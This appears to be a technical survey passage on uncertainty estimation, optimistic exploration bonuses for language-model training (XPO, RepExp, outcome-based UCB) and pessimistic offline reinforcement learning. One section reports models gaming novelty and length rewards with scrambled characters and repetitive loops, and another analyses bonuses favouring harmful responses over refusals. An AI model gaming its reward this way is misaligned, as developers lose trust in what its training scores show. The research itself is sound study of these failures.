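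Li and colleagues put the number of directions at around (1/2ε)^(d/2). With ε = 0.1, this means millions of directions in 20 dimensions and more than 10³⁴ in 100. Dong and colleagues state a larger bound, of order (1/ε)^(d−1), but their proof spaces the peaks only ε apart, which is close enough that they overlap. The smaller bound is safer to quote and is still exponential in d. Zhang points out that, as a result, the usual regret bound for optimistic algorithms grows at least as fast as the number of episodes and so no longer guarantees any learning.

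If the true reward is a needle, no algorithm can find it quickly, because every reward is zero until the learner hits the right cap, which leaves no slope to follow. Dong and colleagues show that a learner that has tested up to half of the possible directions may still have an even chance of having seen only zeros.

Their result on optimism is more troubling, because there the true reward is easy to learn. They consider rewards of the form

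(1/64)·θ₁ᵀa + α·max(0, θ₂ᵀa − 31/32),

where the action a is a unit vector and α lies between 0 and 1. A two-layer network can represent all of these functions. In truth α is zero, so the reward is linear and its maximum is 1/64. A learner who assumed a linear reward could work out θ₁ from d well-chosen trials.

An upper-confidence algorithm instead picks the action with the highest reward consistent with its data. Any untested region might contain a needle with α = 1, which could add 1/32 to the reward, twice the best true reward. The algorithm tests an action there, finds no needle, and rules out only needles within about 14 degrees of that direction. It then tries the next region. The number of trials it needs grows at least as fast as 2^d, even though the true reward is linear.

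The same construction would keep a pessimistic agent on its baseline policy almost indefinitely. If the cost function could contain needles high enough to exceed the budget, the agent could never show that an untested action was safe without testing something very close to it.

### Is the worst case the right one?

These bounds concern the worst function in a class, and a practical network may never have to represent anything like a needle. Every algorithm fails on needle rewards, so the tasks that deep reinforcement learning has solved cannot have had them. *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists several works showing that guarantees based on the eluder dimension can be too loose to describe how much data a problem needs. Models that are far from linear can also have a small eluder dimension. Li and colleagues give the example of parity functions on d bits, which have an eluder dimension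 of at most d, although writing them as monotone functions of linear features takes at least about 2^(d/2) features.

Bakhtiari and colleagues make the objection precise for logistic models, which pass a linear score through an S-shaped curve. They prove that the eluder dimension of the whole class can grow exponentially with S, the limit on the size of the weights, although their constants are so small that the growth only appears when S is in the thousands. The dimension falls to about d times a logarithm if one counts only models whose expected loss is close to that of the true model. As a result, the part of their regret bound that grows with the square root of the number of rounds has no exponential factor. The bound still has a separate term for the regret incurred before the learner gets close to the true model, and this term is proportional to e^S, which is about 22,000 for S = 10.

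This is a good answer for an average reward, but it is less reassuring for safety because harm can be confined to a small region. A system that behaves well on every ordinary input may fail on one unusual combination of words or sensor readings, and an estimate based on typical inputs would not reveal that failure.

Because of their lower bounds, Dong and colleagues aim only for an approximate local optimum, an action that no small change would improve much. Their algorithm, ViOlin, trains a model to predict the reward and its slope and curvature near the previous action. It then takes the action with the highest predicted reward, without adding a bonus for uncertainty. For two-layer networks, its regret against the worst approximate local optimum grows like T^(3/4) over T rounds, regardless of the number of action dimensions.

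This result assumes rewards without noise. For noisy rewards, Dong and colleagues construct a problem in which any algorithm needs a number of trials proportional to the dimension. Their goal is also of limited use for safety because it does not include a cost budget. A local optimum of the reward may violate the constraint, and the method provides no margin of error for the actions it tries before reaching one.

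### Ensembles and random targets

Practical methods estimate uncertainty from one or a few networks, and researchers judge them mainly by calibration. A forecast is calibrated if events it gives an 80% probability happen 80% of the time. Calibration is weaker than the validity of a confidence set because it only has to hold on average. The 95% intervals of a calibrated method miss the true value in about 500 of 10,000 situations, and an agent that searches for actions with high reward and low apparent cost may be drawn to those 500 situations.

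The usual benchmark is the deep ensemble. As *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) describes it, developers train several networks with the same architecture and data but different random seeds. They average the networks' predictions to get an estimate and use the spread to measure uncertainty. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026) report in their survey, *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, that ensembles consistently beat approximate Bayesian methods on accuracy, calibration and the detection of unfamiliar inputs. The advantage narrows when the individual networks are properly calibrated. Ensembles typically have five members, and adding more brings diminishing returns.

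The spread only shows how much the random seed matters. If five networks predict costs of 0.09, 0.10, 0.11, 0.12 and 0.13 for an untried action, their standard deviation is 0.016. But if all five trained on data in which speed and crowding never occurred together, they may have extrapolated in the same wrong way, and a true cost of 0.52 is quite possible. Far from the data, their agreement is as much evidence about their architecture and training method as about the true cost.

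Random network distillation (RND) takes less computation. It trains one network to imitate the outputs of another, which has fixed random weights, on the inputs seen so far. The imitation error should be small on familiar inputs and large on new ones. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (2018) introduced the method and interprets the error as the uncertainty in predicting a function that is always zero. The method therefore uses no rewards or costs, and does not distinguish important new inputs from unimportant ones. The error can also be small far from the data if the trained network happens to imitate the fixed one well there, which makes new inputs look familiar.

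Zanger, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove in *On the Equivalence of Random Network Distillation, Deep Ensembles, and Bayesian Inference* that, for infinitely wide networks, half the average squared error of an RND network with K outputs has the same distribution as the variance of an ensemble of K + 1 networks. They also trained two-layer networks of various widths on ten data points and found that the difference between the two quantities shrank as the networks became wider. How the methods compare at finite width, where networks learn features, remains open.

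The theorem also lets us estimate how noisy a small ensemble is. The variance among five networks has a typical error of about 70% relative to that of an infinite ensemble, and in almost 2% of draws it is less than a tenth of the infinite ensemble's variance. An agent that relies on the ensemble to rule out harm will therefore sometimes see near-perfect agreement by chance.

### Gaussian processes and infinitely wide networks

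A Gaussian process starts from a kernel K(x, x′), which states in advance how closely the values at two inputs should be related. After noise-free observations at inputs X, the variance at a new input x is

K(x, x) − K(x, X) K(X, X)⁻¹ K(X, x).

With a single observation and the kernel exp(−distance²/2), the standard deviation is 0 at the observation, 0.80 at a distance of 1, and almost exactly 1, its starting value, at a distance of 3. A cautious agent needs the standard deviation to return to its starting value far from the data. The probabilities are right if the kernel describes the true function. If the cost actually varies over distances of 0.2, this kernel still gives a standard deviation of 0.20 at that distance, which is far too small. Choosing a good kernel is hardest for images and text, where plain distance between inputs means little.

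The neural tangent kernel is an attempt to derive the kernel from the network itself. Two inputs are similar under this kernel if a small change in the weights affects their outputs in the same way. Formally, the kernel is the inner product of the gradients of the output with respect to the weights, taken at the two inputs. In an infinitely wide network with the standard scaling, this kernel stays constant throughout training and the trained network makes the same predictions as a kernel regression, so the theory of linear models applies again.

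Even so, an ordinary ensemble of such networks does not give the Bayesian answer. Zanger and colleagues trace this to a mismatch between two kernels, one describing how untrained networks vary and the other how training on one input affects predictions on others. They construct a target for RND that makes the two kernels match, and prove that RND's errors are then exact samples from the Bayesian uncertainty.

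Another weakness is that the uncertainty formulas use the training inputs but not the observed values, so an unexpected collision changes the predicted cost without widening the uncertainty anywhere. Kernels do not avoid the needle problem either. Dong and colleagues observe that the learning guarantee for NeuralUCB, an optimistic algorithm based on the tangent kernel, depends on an "effective dimension" that should be exponentially large for their hard examples. A fixed kernel also leaves out feature learning, which was the reason for using a network.

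### Uncertainty in the last layer

A simpler approach is to freeze a trained network's features and treat only its last layer as uncertain. For a numerical prediction with Gaussian noise, a Bayesian analysis gives a variance proportional to hᵀΣ⁻¹h, where h now contains the activations just before the output. This gives the elliptical bonus again, with learned features, and RepExp uses it to guide exploration by language models. The common Laplace version needs no retraining. Gillis and Trappenberg report that even a minimal Bayesian treatment of the last layer reduces overconfidence in ReLU networks.

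The estimate would be trustworthy if the features were right. But if the robot's network gives a glass door the same activations as an open doorway, the two have the same bonus. Thousands of trips through open doorways then make the glass door look well explored, and nothing in the last layer can reveal the mistake.

SNGP (spectral-normalised neural Gaussian process) is designed to prevent this. It constrains the earlier layers so that inputs that are far apart stay far apart in the features, and it replaces the last layer with an approximate Gaussian process. According to Gillis and Trappenberg, it matches the calibration of a deep ensemble while using close to the compute of running one network. However, it still represents only one way of fitting the data. Gillis and Trappenberg also cite evidence that the reliability of related single-network methods depends on the architecture and the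 details of training.

### Recalibration and large models

Recalibration corrects a network's confidence without changing the network itself. In temperature scaling, developers choose one number using held-out data and divide the network's scores by it before converting them to probabilities. For example, a score of 4 from a binary classifier gives 98% confidence, and dividing the score by 2 reduces that to 88%. The predicted class never changes. The method works well on data similar to the held-out set and takes very little compute.

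But the same number applies to every input, so if an unfamiliar input produces a score of 10, the corrected confidence is still 99.3%. Gillis and Trappenberg stress that recalibrated networks can remain confidently wrong when the data change. They note that modern networks are often better calibrated than older ones even without correction, but that does not remove this problem. Conformal methods add a guarantee for finite samples, but this guarantee also requires new data to resemble the old.

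The best of these methods takes a lot of compute for language models, because five independent members require five training runs. Some ensembles need less compute because their members share most of their weights, but recent evidence suggests that this makes the members too similar to serve their purpose. Gillis and Trappenberg cite a 2026 finding by Zamyatin and colleagues that the members of BatchEnsemble, a popular weight-sharing method, compute nearly identical functions. They also cite Kirsch's 2025 work on large models, in which implicit weight sharing made nominally independent members behave like a much smaller ensemble. Language models fine-tuned from the same pretrained model start with the same weights, so there is reason to expect the same problem, including in the reward-model ensembles that developers use to make training more cautious.

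A language model's own probabilities don't provide a valid confidence set either. They describe which word is likely to come next, and the probability of a sentence depends on its wording as well as its content, so two phrasings of the same dangerous instruction can have very different probabilities. Developers can train a classifier to estimate whether a response is harmful and calibrate it on known examples, but a new kind of request is again outside the calibration data.

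## Does optimism still guide exploration?

Optimistic algorithms add a bonus to the estimated reward of rarely tried options, so that a few unlucky trials do not rule out a good one. In the tabular setting, the bonus is a valid margin of error, and the proof of low regret depends on that. Large networks have no usable margin of this kind, so the case for bonuses in language model training rests mainly on analogy and experiment. The experiments show that bonuses help keep a model's answers varied, but the evidence that they produce new abilities is weaker.

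### Why a bonus works in a table

The standard method is the upper confidence bound, or UCB. At trial t, the agent picks the action a with the highest score

r̂(a) + √(2 ln t / n(a)),

where r̂(a) is the action's average reward so far and n(a) is the number of times the agent has tried it. As in other optimistic algorithms, if every average is within its margin of the truth, the chosen action must score at least the best action's true reward. An action whose true reward is lower by Δ can only do so while twice its margin is at least Δ, which means while n(a) ≤ 8 ln t / Δ².

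With true rewards of 0.7 and 0.5, the agent picks the worse action at most about 1,840 times in 10,000 trials, for a total loss of at most 368. In a million trials, it picks the worse action at most 2,760 times and loses at most 553. *Think Longer to Explore Deeper* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) restates the known result that no algorithm can improve on logarithmic growth in this loss.

In video games, the same screen rarely appears twice, so from about 2016 researchers replaced raw counts with pseudo-counts, which they derived from a model of how likely each screen was. Others added a bonus for curiosity, measured by how badly a network predicted what would happen next. In *Count Counts*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) object that curiosity methods have no theory of how fast this bonus should shrink. They give Montezuma's Revenge as a notoriously hard case for exploration. The game gives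 reward only after a long, exact sequence of moves, which an agent acting at random almost never completes.

MERCI, an exploration method for language models, estimates visit counts with coin flips. Each time a state occurs, the program draws a random +1 or −1 and trains a network to predict it from the state. After n visits, the best prediction is the average of the n flips. The square of that average has an expected value of 1/n, so the network's squared output estimates 1/n. MERCI uses 20 coins at once to reduce the noise. For a state unlike any earlier one, the estimate depends on how the network extrapolates.

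### XPO adds optimism to DPO

Language models usually explore passively. In online DPO, the current model answers a prompt twice, a rater picks the better answer, and the developers refit the model to all the comparisons so far. Nothing pushes the model towards responses it has not tried. Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, construct a problem with only two possible responses in which online DPO fails. If it has made no more than about ½·exp(1/(8β)) comparisons, where β is the weight of the KL penalty, there is a fixed chance that every policy so far falls short of the best by at least 1/8. This limit is about 134,000 comparisons when β = 0.01 and 36 billion when β = 0.005.

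Their algorithm, XPO, adds one term to the DPO loss:

α · Σ log π(ỹ),

where the responses ỹ come from the reference policy and α sets the strength of the optimism. Training minimises the loss, so this term lowers the probability of those responses and moves it to others.

This counts as optimism because DPO treats every policy as an implicit reward model. A policy π implies that response B has a higher reward than response A by

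β · log(π(B)/π_ref(B)) − β · log(π(A)/π_ref(A)).

Suppose the reference policy gives response A 999 times in 1,000 and response B once, and β = 0.1. A policy that gives each response half the time implies that B's reward is higher than A's by 0.1 · ln 999, or about 0.69. Moving probability from A to B therefore means assuming that B is good. If B is good, the model has found a better response; otherwise, raters will prefer A whenever the model produces B, and the DPO part of the loss will move the probability back.

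XPO needs a number of comparisons proportional to C/ε² to get within ε of the best policy, without the exponential dependence on 1/β. C is the "coverability" of the problem, which is like coverage but measured against the best possible data-collecting policy instead of the reference policy. With two responses, C is at most 2, because a policy that gives each response half the time covers both.

However, the full bound also contains a factor of e^(4R), where R is the range of the rewards. This factor is about 55 for R = 1 and about 485 million for R = 5. Xie and colleagues regard such an exponential as intrinsic to the preference model. When one response is far better than the other, it wins almost every comparison, so the comparisons give little information about how much better it is.

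Xie and colleagues tested XPO on a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters, over three rounds of training. On AlpacaEval 2, a chat benchmark, the model's length-adjusted win rate rose from 9.1% to 29.4%, compared with 27.3% for the same training without the bonus. On Arena-Hard, it scored 27.2 with the bonus and 24.9 without it. They caution that runs with different random seeds can differ by 3 to 4 points, so neither gap is firm evidence that the bonus helps. A simpler heuristic did about as well: a model trained on the best and worst of eight responses scored 31.7% on AlpacaEval 2 and 23.1 on Arena-Hard, although this required four times as many responses.

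### Less data, but not less computation

The extra term makes XPO's loss non-convex, so gradient descent may not find the policy that the theorem describes. Foster and colleagues show that this is more than a flaw of one algorithm. They count reward queries, which measure data, separately from responses drawn from the model, which measure computation. For policies that are linear in d known features, XPO needs about d²/ε² reward queries, however poor the coverage. But any algorithm that uses far fewer reward queries than there are possible responses must draw at least of the order of

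min{coverage, exp(R_max/β)}

responses, where R_max is the largest reward. The second term appears because the KL penalty limits how far the best policy can move, so it can multiply the probability of a response by at most exp(R_max/β). With R_max = 1 and β = 0.05, that is 485 million, or 22,000 with the smaller exponent in the exact theorem. If the coverage number is 1,000, an algorithm therefore needs about 1,000 draws, provided the problem has several thousand features.

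The proof uses a problem with one good response, unknown to the learner, that the reference policy rarely gives. The learner can guess at the policy's weights until it finds some that make this response likely, which takes a number of attempts exponential in d. Or it can keep sampling from the reference policy until the response appears, which takes about as many draws as the coverage number. A bonus makes new responses more attractive, but the learner still has to produce them. The bound assumes that responses come only from the model, so it doesn't apply if an expert writes out the good response.

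Foster and colleagues also give an algorithm, SpannerSampling, that comes close to the limit. It draws many pairs of responses from the reference policy and queries their rewards only if the difference between their features is new by the elliptical measure. The number of reward queries stays bounded however many pairs it draws, because d features allow only a limited number of new directions. The algorithm then fits a linear reward model and explores further by rejection sampling, drawing candidates from the reference policy and accepting each with probability proportional to exp(estimated reward/β). Where the features are still unfamiliar, it gives the candidate the same score as an ordinary response instead of using the estimate.

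SpannerSampling thus chooses novel responses to be rated, but does not assume that unknown responses are good. It is also far from practical, since with 10 features, R_max = 1, β = ε = 0.1 and a coverage number of 1,000, its bounds give about 10,000 reward queries and 10¹³ draws, ignoring constants and logarithms.

Changing the training objective cannot achieve the same result, because the method still explores by sampling from some policy in the linear class. Foster and colleagues encode a hard logic problem in the features, so that each response stands for a clause and the policy's weights stand for an assignment of true and false. Almost every policy then gives a useless response nearly all the time. The exceptions are policies whose weights satisfy many of the clauses, and finding those means solving the logic problem. If such problems take exponential time, no method of this kind can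 be efficient in both data and computation. Rejection sampling avoids this limit because it can produce distributions that no policy in the class represents.

These are worst-case results for linear policies, so they do not show that XPO must fail on a real model. Foster and colleagues also prove that exploring token by token can greatly reduce computation. If the best policy at most doubles the probability of each token, the coverage number is at most 2 for single tokens but can be 2¹⁰⁰ for whole responses of 100 tokens. This result requires the best policy to have the linear form at every token.

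### RepExp looks for novelty in hidden states

Current training on problems with checkable answers has a related difficulty. GRPO learns from differences in reward within a group of responses, so it learns nothing from a group in which every response is wrong. If a model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, more than 99% of groups of eight will contain no correct response.

*Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models* (Tuyls, Foster and colleagues, 2025) adapts the ideas behind SpannerSampling to this setting. Its method, RepExp, averages the model's last-layer activations over all the tokens of a response, compresses the result to 512 numbers, and uses these as the features in the elliptical bonus.

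The first tests used the bonus without any training. In most tests, a model generated 6,400 responses to each problem. RepExp then picked responses one by one, each time choosing the one least like those already picked, until a checker found a correct one. The tests covered school and competition mathematics, Python programming and the number puzzle Game of 24, with models of 0.5 to 32 billion parameters from the Qwen, Llama, Phi and Mistral families. For Qwen-2.5-14B-Instruct, RepExp improved on random picking by over 50% on four of the five tasks, measured by the number of responses the checker had to examine. RepExp doesn't reduce the amount of generation, because the model must write all the responses before the picking starts.

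The benefit depends on the quality of the features. Stronger models almost always gained, but the weakest gained nothing or did worse. RepExp also failed to help when the pool came from high-temperature sampling, which makes a model's output more random. Tuyls and colleagues suspect that incoherent responses look novel but are no more likely to be correct.

During training, RepExp adds the bonus to GRPO's reward. The evaluation used pass@k, the chance that at least one of k responses is correct. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters trained with RepExp needed 80 responses to match the GRPO version's pass@256. Across three benchmarks, RepExp needed 3.2 to 13.4 times fewer responses to reach that level. At small k, it sometimes did slightly worse than GRPO.

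Unlike the tabular bonus, the RepExp bonus depends only on how each response compares with the others in its group, with no record kept from earlier rounds. The bonus therefore does not shrink as the model learns about a problem, and the UCB argument no longer applies.

### Outcome-based UCB counts final answers

Song, Kempe and Munos (2025) return to real counts in *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning*. A mathematics problem has an astronomical number of possible written solutions but few distinct final answers. Even after many samples, their models gave fewer than 50 distinct answers per question on average. Outcome-based UCB gives each answer a bonus proportional to 1/√N, where N is the number of times the model has given that answer to that question.

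Llama and Qwen models with 7 to 8 billion parameters were trained on an easier and a harder set of competition problems. The plain bonus helped the models solve more training questions, but accuracy on test questions fell in three of four cases. A variant subtracts a constant from the bonus to penalize common answers. With a constant of ½, the adjusted bonus for an answer is positive until the model has given that answer four times, and negative after that.

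| Model and training set | GRPO | Plain bonus | Bonus minus a constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, easier | 23.1% | 23.6% | 24.2% |
| Llama, harder | 21.8% | 21.4% | 24.3% |
| Qwen, easier | 38.5% | 37.9% | 39.5% |
| Qwen, harder | 40.3% | 39.7% | 41.9% |

The percentages are for single responses to test questions, at the best point in training.

Song and colleagues suspect that the plain bonus gives poor results because repeated visits to wrong answers harm performance on new questions. UCB's bonus makes up for noise in the estimated rewards, but the reward for a mathematical answer has no noise. Once the checker has rejected an answer, there is nothing more to learn about it, yet the bonus keeps rewarding the model for giving it again.

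In their theory, K is the number of possible lines of reasoning and m is the much smaller number of final answers. If learning about one line of reasoning reveals nothing about others that lead to the same answer, the regret over T trials is still of order min{T, K} in the worst case. If seeing an answer once lets the learner identify every line of reasoning that leads to it, the regret falls to √(mT log T). The guarantee from the counts therefore depends on an assumption about how the network generalises, which tabular methods don't need.

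### New abilities or preserved diversity?

Ordinary training can raise a model's accuracy while reducing the range of problems it can solve. Suppose a model solves each of two problems 5% of the time, and training makes it solve one always and the other never. Its average success rate with one response rises from 5% to 50%, but its chance of solving a problem at least once in 256 responses falls from nearly 100% to 50%. Song and colleagues found that the loss of variety spreads to problems the model has not yet solved. Over a long run, GRPO solved fewer training questions than the original model with the same number of samples.

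Much of the benefit of exploration bonuses comes from limiting this loss. Zhang and colleagues trained a Llama model to write database queries and tested it on an unfamiliar benchmark, Spider. The original model solved 94.6% of the problems within 16 attempts. Training with GRPO reduced this to 82.9%, and adding the MERCI exploration bonus raised it only to 85.6%.

Some evidence suggests that exploration bonuses do more than preserve what the original model could already do. Given 256 attempts at each of the 30 AIME 2025 problems, a Qwen model solved 16 before training, 15 after GRPO and 18 after GRPO with MERCI. Tuyls and colleagues found that responses from RepExp's model were less probable under the original model, whereas GRPO's were more probable, although improbable text doesn't necessarily show a new skill.

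Song and colleagues also assembled 996 questions that the Llama model had failed 512 times in a row. Their bonuses increased the number it solved during training but did not meaningfully improve its performance on the test questions. Failing 512 times also doesn't prove that the model lacks an ability, since a model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts has a 60% chance of failing that often. The bonuses may only have helped the model find solutions it could already produce, as the coverage bound would also suggest.

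### Models can game the bonus

In a tabular problem, once the agent has tried every action in every state often enough, the novelty bonuses are small and only the real reward matters. In language, almost all possible responses are gibberish and almost all are new, so a model can keep earning novelty bonuses without solving anything.

Wang and colleagues saw this happen when they rewarded a model for the number of distinct short sequences of tokens in its reasoning. Variety rose sharply at first, but then the model began to fill its responses with scrambled characters and irrelevant mathematical symbols, and its accuracy fell.

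Wang and colleagues replaced the count with a penalty for wrong answers that were too short and another for repetition. With this change, the average score of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on five mathematics benchmarks rose from 49.4% to 53.8%. But the model could also game the length target, and it produced repetitive loops when they required 8,000 extra tokens at once.

Other researchers try to stop the model from exploiting the exploration bonus. MERCI ignores isolated spikes in its novelty estimate and removes the bonus from rare characters and needless code. Song and colleagues apply their bonus only to the reasoning and exclude the final answer from the update, because the model could otherwise earn the bonus by attaching an unusual answer to the same reasoning. These filters catch the exploits their designers anticipated, whereas UCB's guarantee in the tabular setting doesn't depend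 on anticipating exploits.

### The bonus also rewards novel harm

A wrong answer to a mathematics problem does no damage, so none of these methods includes a cost budget. The same bonuses could cause harm on dangerous requests. If the reference policy refuses such a request 999 times in 1,000, almost all the responses that XPO samples from it are refusals, and the optimism term lowers their probability. Raters can reverse this, but only after the model has produced a harmful response for them to reject.

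RepExp would have a similar effect. Suppose a group of eight responses contains seven refusals with identical features and one harmful answer with unrelated features. If all feature vectors have length 1 and the constant on the diagonal is 1, each refusal gets a bonus of 1/8 and the harmful answer gets 1/2. Unless the reward for refusing outweighs this difference, training favours the harmful answer because it is unusual.

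This may be acceptable when only a rater sees the text, but an agent that sends email or runs code during training may cause harm while exploring. OptPess-LP avoids this because the uncertainty that makes an untried action attractive also raises its estimated cost. Tuyls and colleagues leave open how to encourage exploration without checkable rewards while also preventing models from gaming the reward. In such settings, developers who add a novelty bonus also need a separate limit on harm that works on responses the model has never produced before.

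## Does pessimism still protect against errors in the data or the reward?

A novelty bonus relies on the learner being able to try an uncertain option and find out whether it is good. The learner can't do this when it has only a fixed set of records, or a reward model that nobody will correct during training. The usual remedy is to subtract the uncertainty from the estimated reward instead of adding it. For tables and linear models, theorists have proved that this makes the learner nearly as good as any policy the records cover. Subtracting uncertainty also helps large networks in many experiments, but often for a different reason from the one in the proof.

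### The lower confidence bound

Suppose a hospital has records of 21 delivery routes. Robots took the usual route 1,000 times, and it always earned a reward of 0.5. They took each of the other 20 routes once. Each of those routes earns 1 with probability ¼ and 0 otherwise, so the usual route is the best on average. But there is a 99.7% chance that at least one of the other routes earned 1 on its only trip. A learner that picks the route with the highest recorded average will then choose a worse route.

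Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, use an example of this kind to motivate the lower-confidence-bound rule. The learner picks the action a with the highest value of

r̂(a) − b(a), with b(a) = √(log(2A/δ) / 2N(a)),

where r̂(a) is the action's average reward, N(a) the number of times it appears in the records, A the number of actions and δ the accepted probability of error. With δ = 5%, the penalty is 0.06 for the usual route and 1.83 for a route with one record. The usual route scores 0.44 and a lucky newcomer scores −0.83.

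If each action's average reward is within its penalty b(a) of its true reward r(a), the chosen action's true reward is at least its score. That score is at least as high as the score of any other action a, which is at least r(a) − 2b(a). So the learner loses at most 2b(a) compared with a, even when the data cover other actions poorly.

For an action that makes up a fraction 1/C of N records, Rashidinejad and colleagues bound the loss by 2√(C log(2A/δ)/N). With 21 routes and 10,000 records, the bound is 0.07 for a route that robots took half the time and 0.16 for one they took a tenth of the time. The bound holds for every action in the records, optimal or not, but doesn't cover actions missing from them.

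Pessimism is not always the best use of the data. If an expert collected the records and chose the best action 80% of the time, the learner can copy the most frequent action. With 100 records, the expected loss from copying is below one in a billion, whereas the pessimistic bound for 21 actions is 0.58. Copying can fail completely if the best action makes up less than half of the records. Rashidinejad and colleagues prove that no setting of δ makes the pessimistic rule optimal for both kinds of data when there is only one situation, although the rule adapts well when there are two or more.

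### Long tasks and the condition on the penalty

Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, extend the idea to tasks with many steps. Their algorithm works backwards from the last step. At each step h it estimates the reward of an action plus the value of whatever follows, and subtracts a penalty Γ_h. The resulting policy loses at most

2 · Σ E[Γ_h(s_h, a_h)]

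compared with the best policy, where the expectation is over the states and actions that the best policy visits. Large penalties elsewhere do no harm to the bound.

This holds only if, with a stated probability, Γ_h exceeds the estimation error at every state, action and step at once. As in the proof for OptPess-LP, this condition stops the learner from favouring a policy just because errors in the data make it look better than it is. Jin and colleagues call this danger "spurious correlation".

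In the linear setting, Γ_h is a multiple of the elliptical bonus from earlier sections, but it is subtracted instead of added. If the data cover the best policy's path, the loss after K recorded episodes is of order d^1.5·H²/√K. With 50 features, 10 steps and 100 million episodes, this loss is about 3.5 out of a possible reward of 10, ignoring constants and logarithms. Jin and colleagues show that no algorithm can improve on their bound by more than factors of d and H.

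The general theorem does not require a table or a linear model, so it would also apply to a neural network if someone could supply a valid penalty that is small along the best policy's path. Without such a penalty, the theorem mostly describes what a good one would have to do.

Even a valid penalty protects the learner only against misestimating reward. Unlike OptPess-LP, this method has no cost budget. If the route best covered by the data also causes the most collisions, the learner will choose it unless collisions reduce the reward. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that the learner also avoids regions the data covers poorly, even when their true value is high.

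### Conservative Q-learning and model-based penalties

Around 2020, researchers developed substitutes for the penalty that work with deep networks. One of them, conservative Q-learning (CQL), adjusts Q-values, which are the expected total reward after taking a given action in a given state. A network may overestimate the Q-value of an action that isn't in the data, and the policy will then learn to choose that action. CQL therefore lowers the Q-values of actions the current policy is likely to choose and raises those of actions in the data. *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) proves that the learned values are a lower bound on the policy's true value, provided that the policy changes slowly and certain other conditions hold.

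The size of the underestimate shows how this differs from the tabular rule. According to *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021), if there is no approximation error, the gap in each state is

Σ (π(a) − π_data(a))² / π_data(a),

where π_data is the policy that collected the data. Suppose that policy chose action A 90% of the time and B 10% of the time. The gap is 1.8 for a policy that chooses each half the time, and 9 for one that always chooses B. The number of records does not appear in the formula. A million records of B would reduce the tabular penalty almost to zero but leave this gap at 9, unless the developers also weakened CQL's penalty. CQL thus measures departure from the data policy more than ignorance.

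This can hurt performance when most of the data are poor. *Reducing Conservativeness* found that, on two simulated running and walking tasks with a mixture of expert and random data, CQL did worse as the share of random data rose. This may be because, under the formula, more random data make the average behaviour less like the expert's, which increases the penalty for acting like the expert.

Model-based methods stay closer to the theory. *MOPO* (2020) learns a model of how the world responds to actions and trains the policy inside that model, on the reward r(s, a) − λu(s, a), where u estimates the model's error. If u is a valid error estimate, the learned policy does about as well as any policy that stays where u is small. In practice, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, u is usually the disagreement within an ensemble, which nobody has proved to be a valid error estimate.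 *MOReL* (2020), a related method, builds a pessimistic model of the world that discourages the policy from leaving known regions.

These penalties are still in use. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) trains policies for real robots from fixed data, using PPO with MOPO's penalty on imagined steps where the model is uncertain.

### Good behaviour from the wrong reward

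If these methods succeed because they account for errors in estimated reward, they should fail when trained on false rewards. Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* by replacing the rewards in standard datasets with zeros, random numbers, or the negatives of the true rewards. They trained about 16,000 agents with five offline algorithms, including CQL.

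Many of the agents trained on false rewards still did well. In the hopper task, a simulated one-legged robot has to move forward without falling over. On several hopper datasets, these agents often beat both the policy that had collected the data and a network trained to imitate it. A few even beat agents trained on the true reward.

This happens because the recording stops when the hopper falls. A pessimistic learner gives a low value to anything that leads out of the data, so it learns behaviour it can keep up for a long time, which for a hopper means staying upright. Li and colleagues prove that a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm approximately solves a CMDP that nobody specified. In this CMDP, an action has a cost of 1 if it never occurs in the data for that state and 0 if it does, and the budget is zero. The constraint the learner follows therefore comes from how people collected the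 data.

The effect disappears when the recordings lack a helpful pattern. Recordings of the half-cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, all last 1,000 steps however well it runs, and false rewards there gave results no better than imitation in most cases. False rewards also did more damage on datasets that mixed many policies, because the learner could stay within the data in several ways and needed the true reward to choose well among them. A more varied dataset is better according to the theory of coverage, but it can make a learner more vulnerable to a bad reward.

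The same mechanism can produce safe behaviour without a specialised algorithm. Li and colleagues took a safety benchmark, deleted every recorded step with a non-zero safety cost, and ran two ordinary pessimistic algorithms on the rest. The results, which they call preliminary, were comparable to those of the best specialised methods, and costs were generally low except on one group of tasks. Their guarantee requires a safe policy that stays within the remaining data. The hospital's robot would have no such policy if deleting every collision from the records left no complete safe route.

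So a good score on such a task is weak evidence that an algorithm estimates its uncertainty well. Li and colleagues recommend also training on false rewards to measure how much of the score comes from the data alone.

### When uncertainty estimates matter

On harder tasks, the estimates themselves matter. In AntMaze, a simulated four-legged robot has to cross a maze, but the recorded data contain only arbitrary journeys through it. The learner must join parts of different journeys, and it is rewarded only at the goal.

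Ghasemipour, Gu and Nachum (2022), in *Why So Pessimistic?*, trained an ensemble of up to 64 separate Q-networks and scored each action by the ensemble's mean minus a multiple of its standard deviation. Their method, MSG, did much better on the two largest-maze tasks than CQL and IQL, the strongest earlier method in their comparison:

| Method | Large maze, first dataset | Large maze, second dataset |
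|---|---|---|
| CQL | 15.8 | 14.9 |
| IQL | 39.6 | 47.5 |
| MSG, 4 networks | 46.8 | 58.2 |
| MSG, 64 networks | 72.6 | 71.4 |

On the hopper and similar tasks, increasing the number of networks from 4 to 64 made no noticeable difference. That fits the survival instinct, since staying near the data is nearly enough on these tasks.

How an ensemble's training targets are set turned out to matter as much as the ensemble's size. Q-networks train on targets that add the immediate reward to the networks' own predicted value of the next state. Many methods give every network in the ensemble the same pessimistic target. Ghasemipour and colleagues analyse infinitely wide networks and show that this can turn the penalty for disagreement between networks into a bonus. With separate targets, each network carries its own errors forward, and the spread of the final predictions reflects how those errors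 accumulated. With a shared target, the algorithm computes the spread first and then passes it through a matrix that describes how the network generalises. Some entries of this matrix can be negative, so a penalty on one action can raise the value of another.

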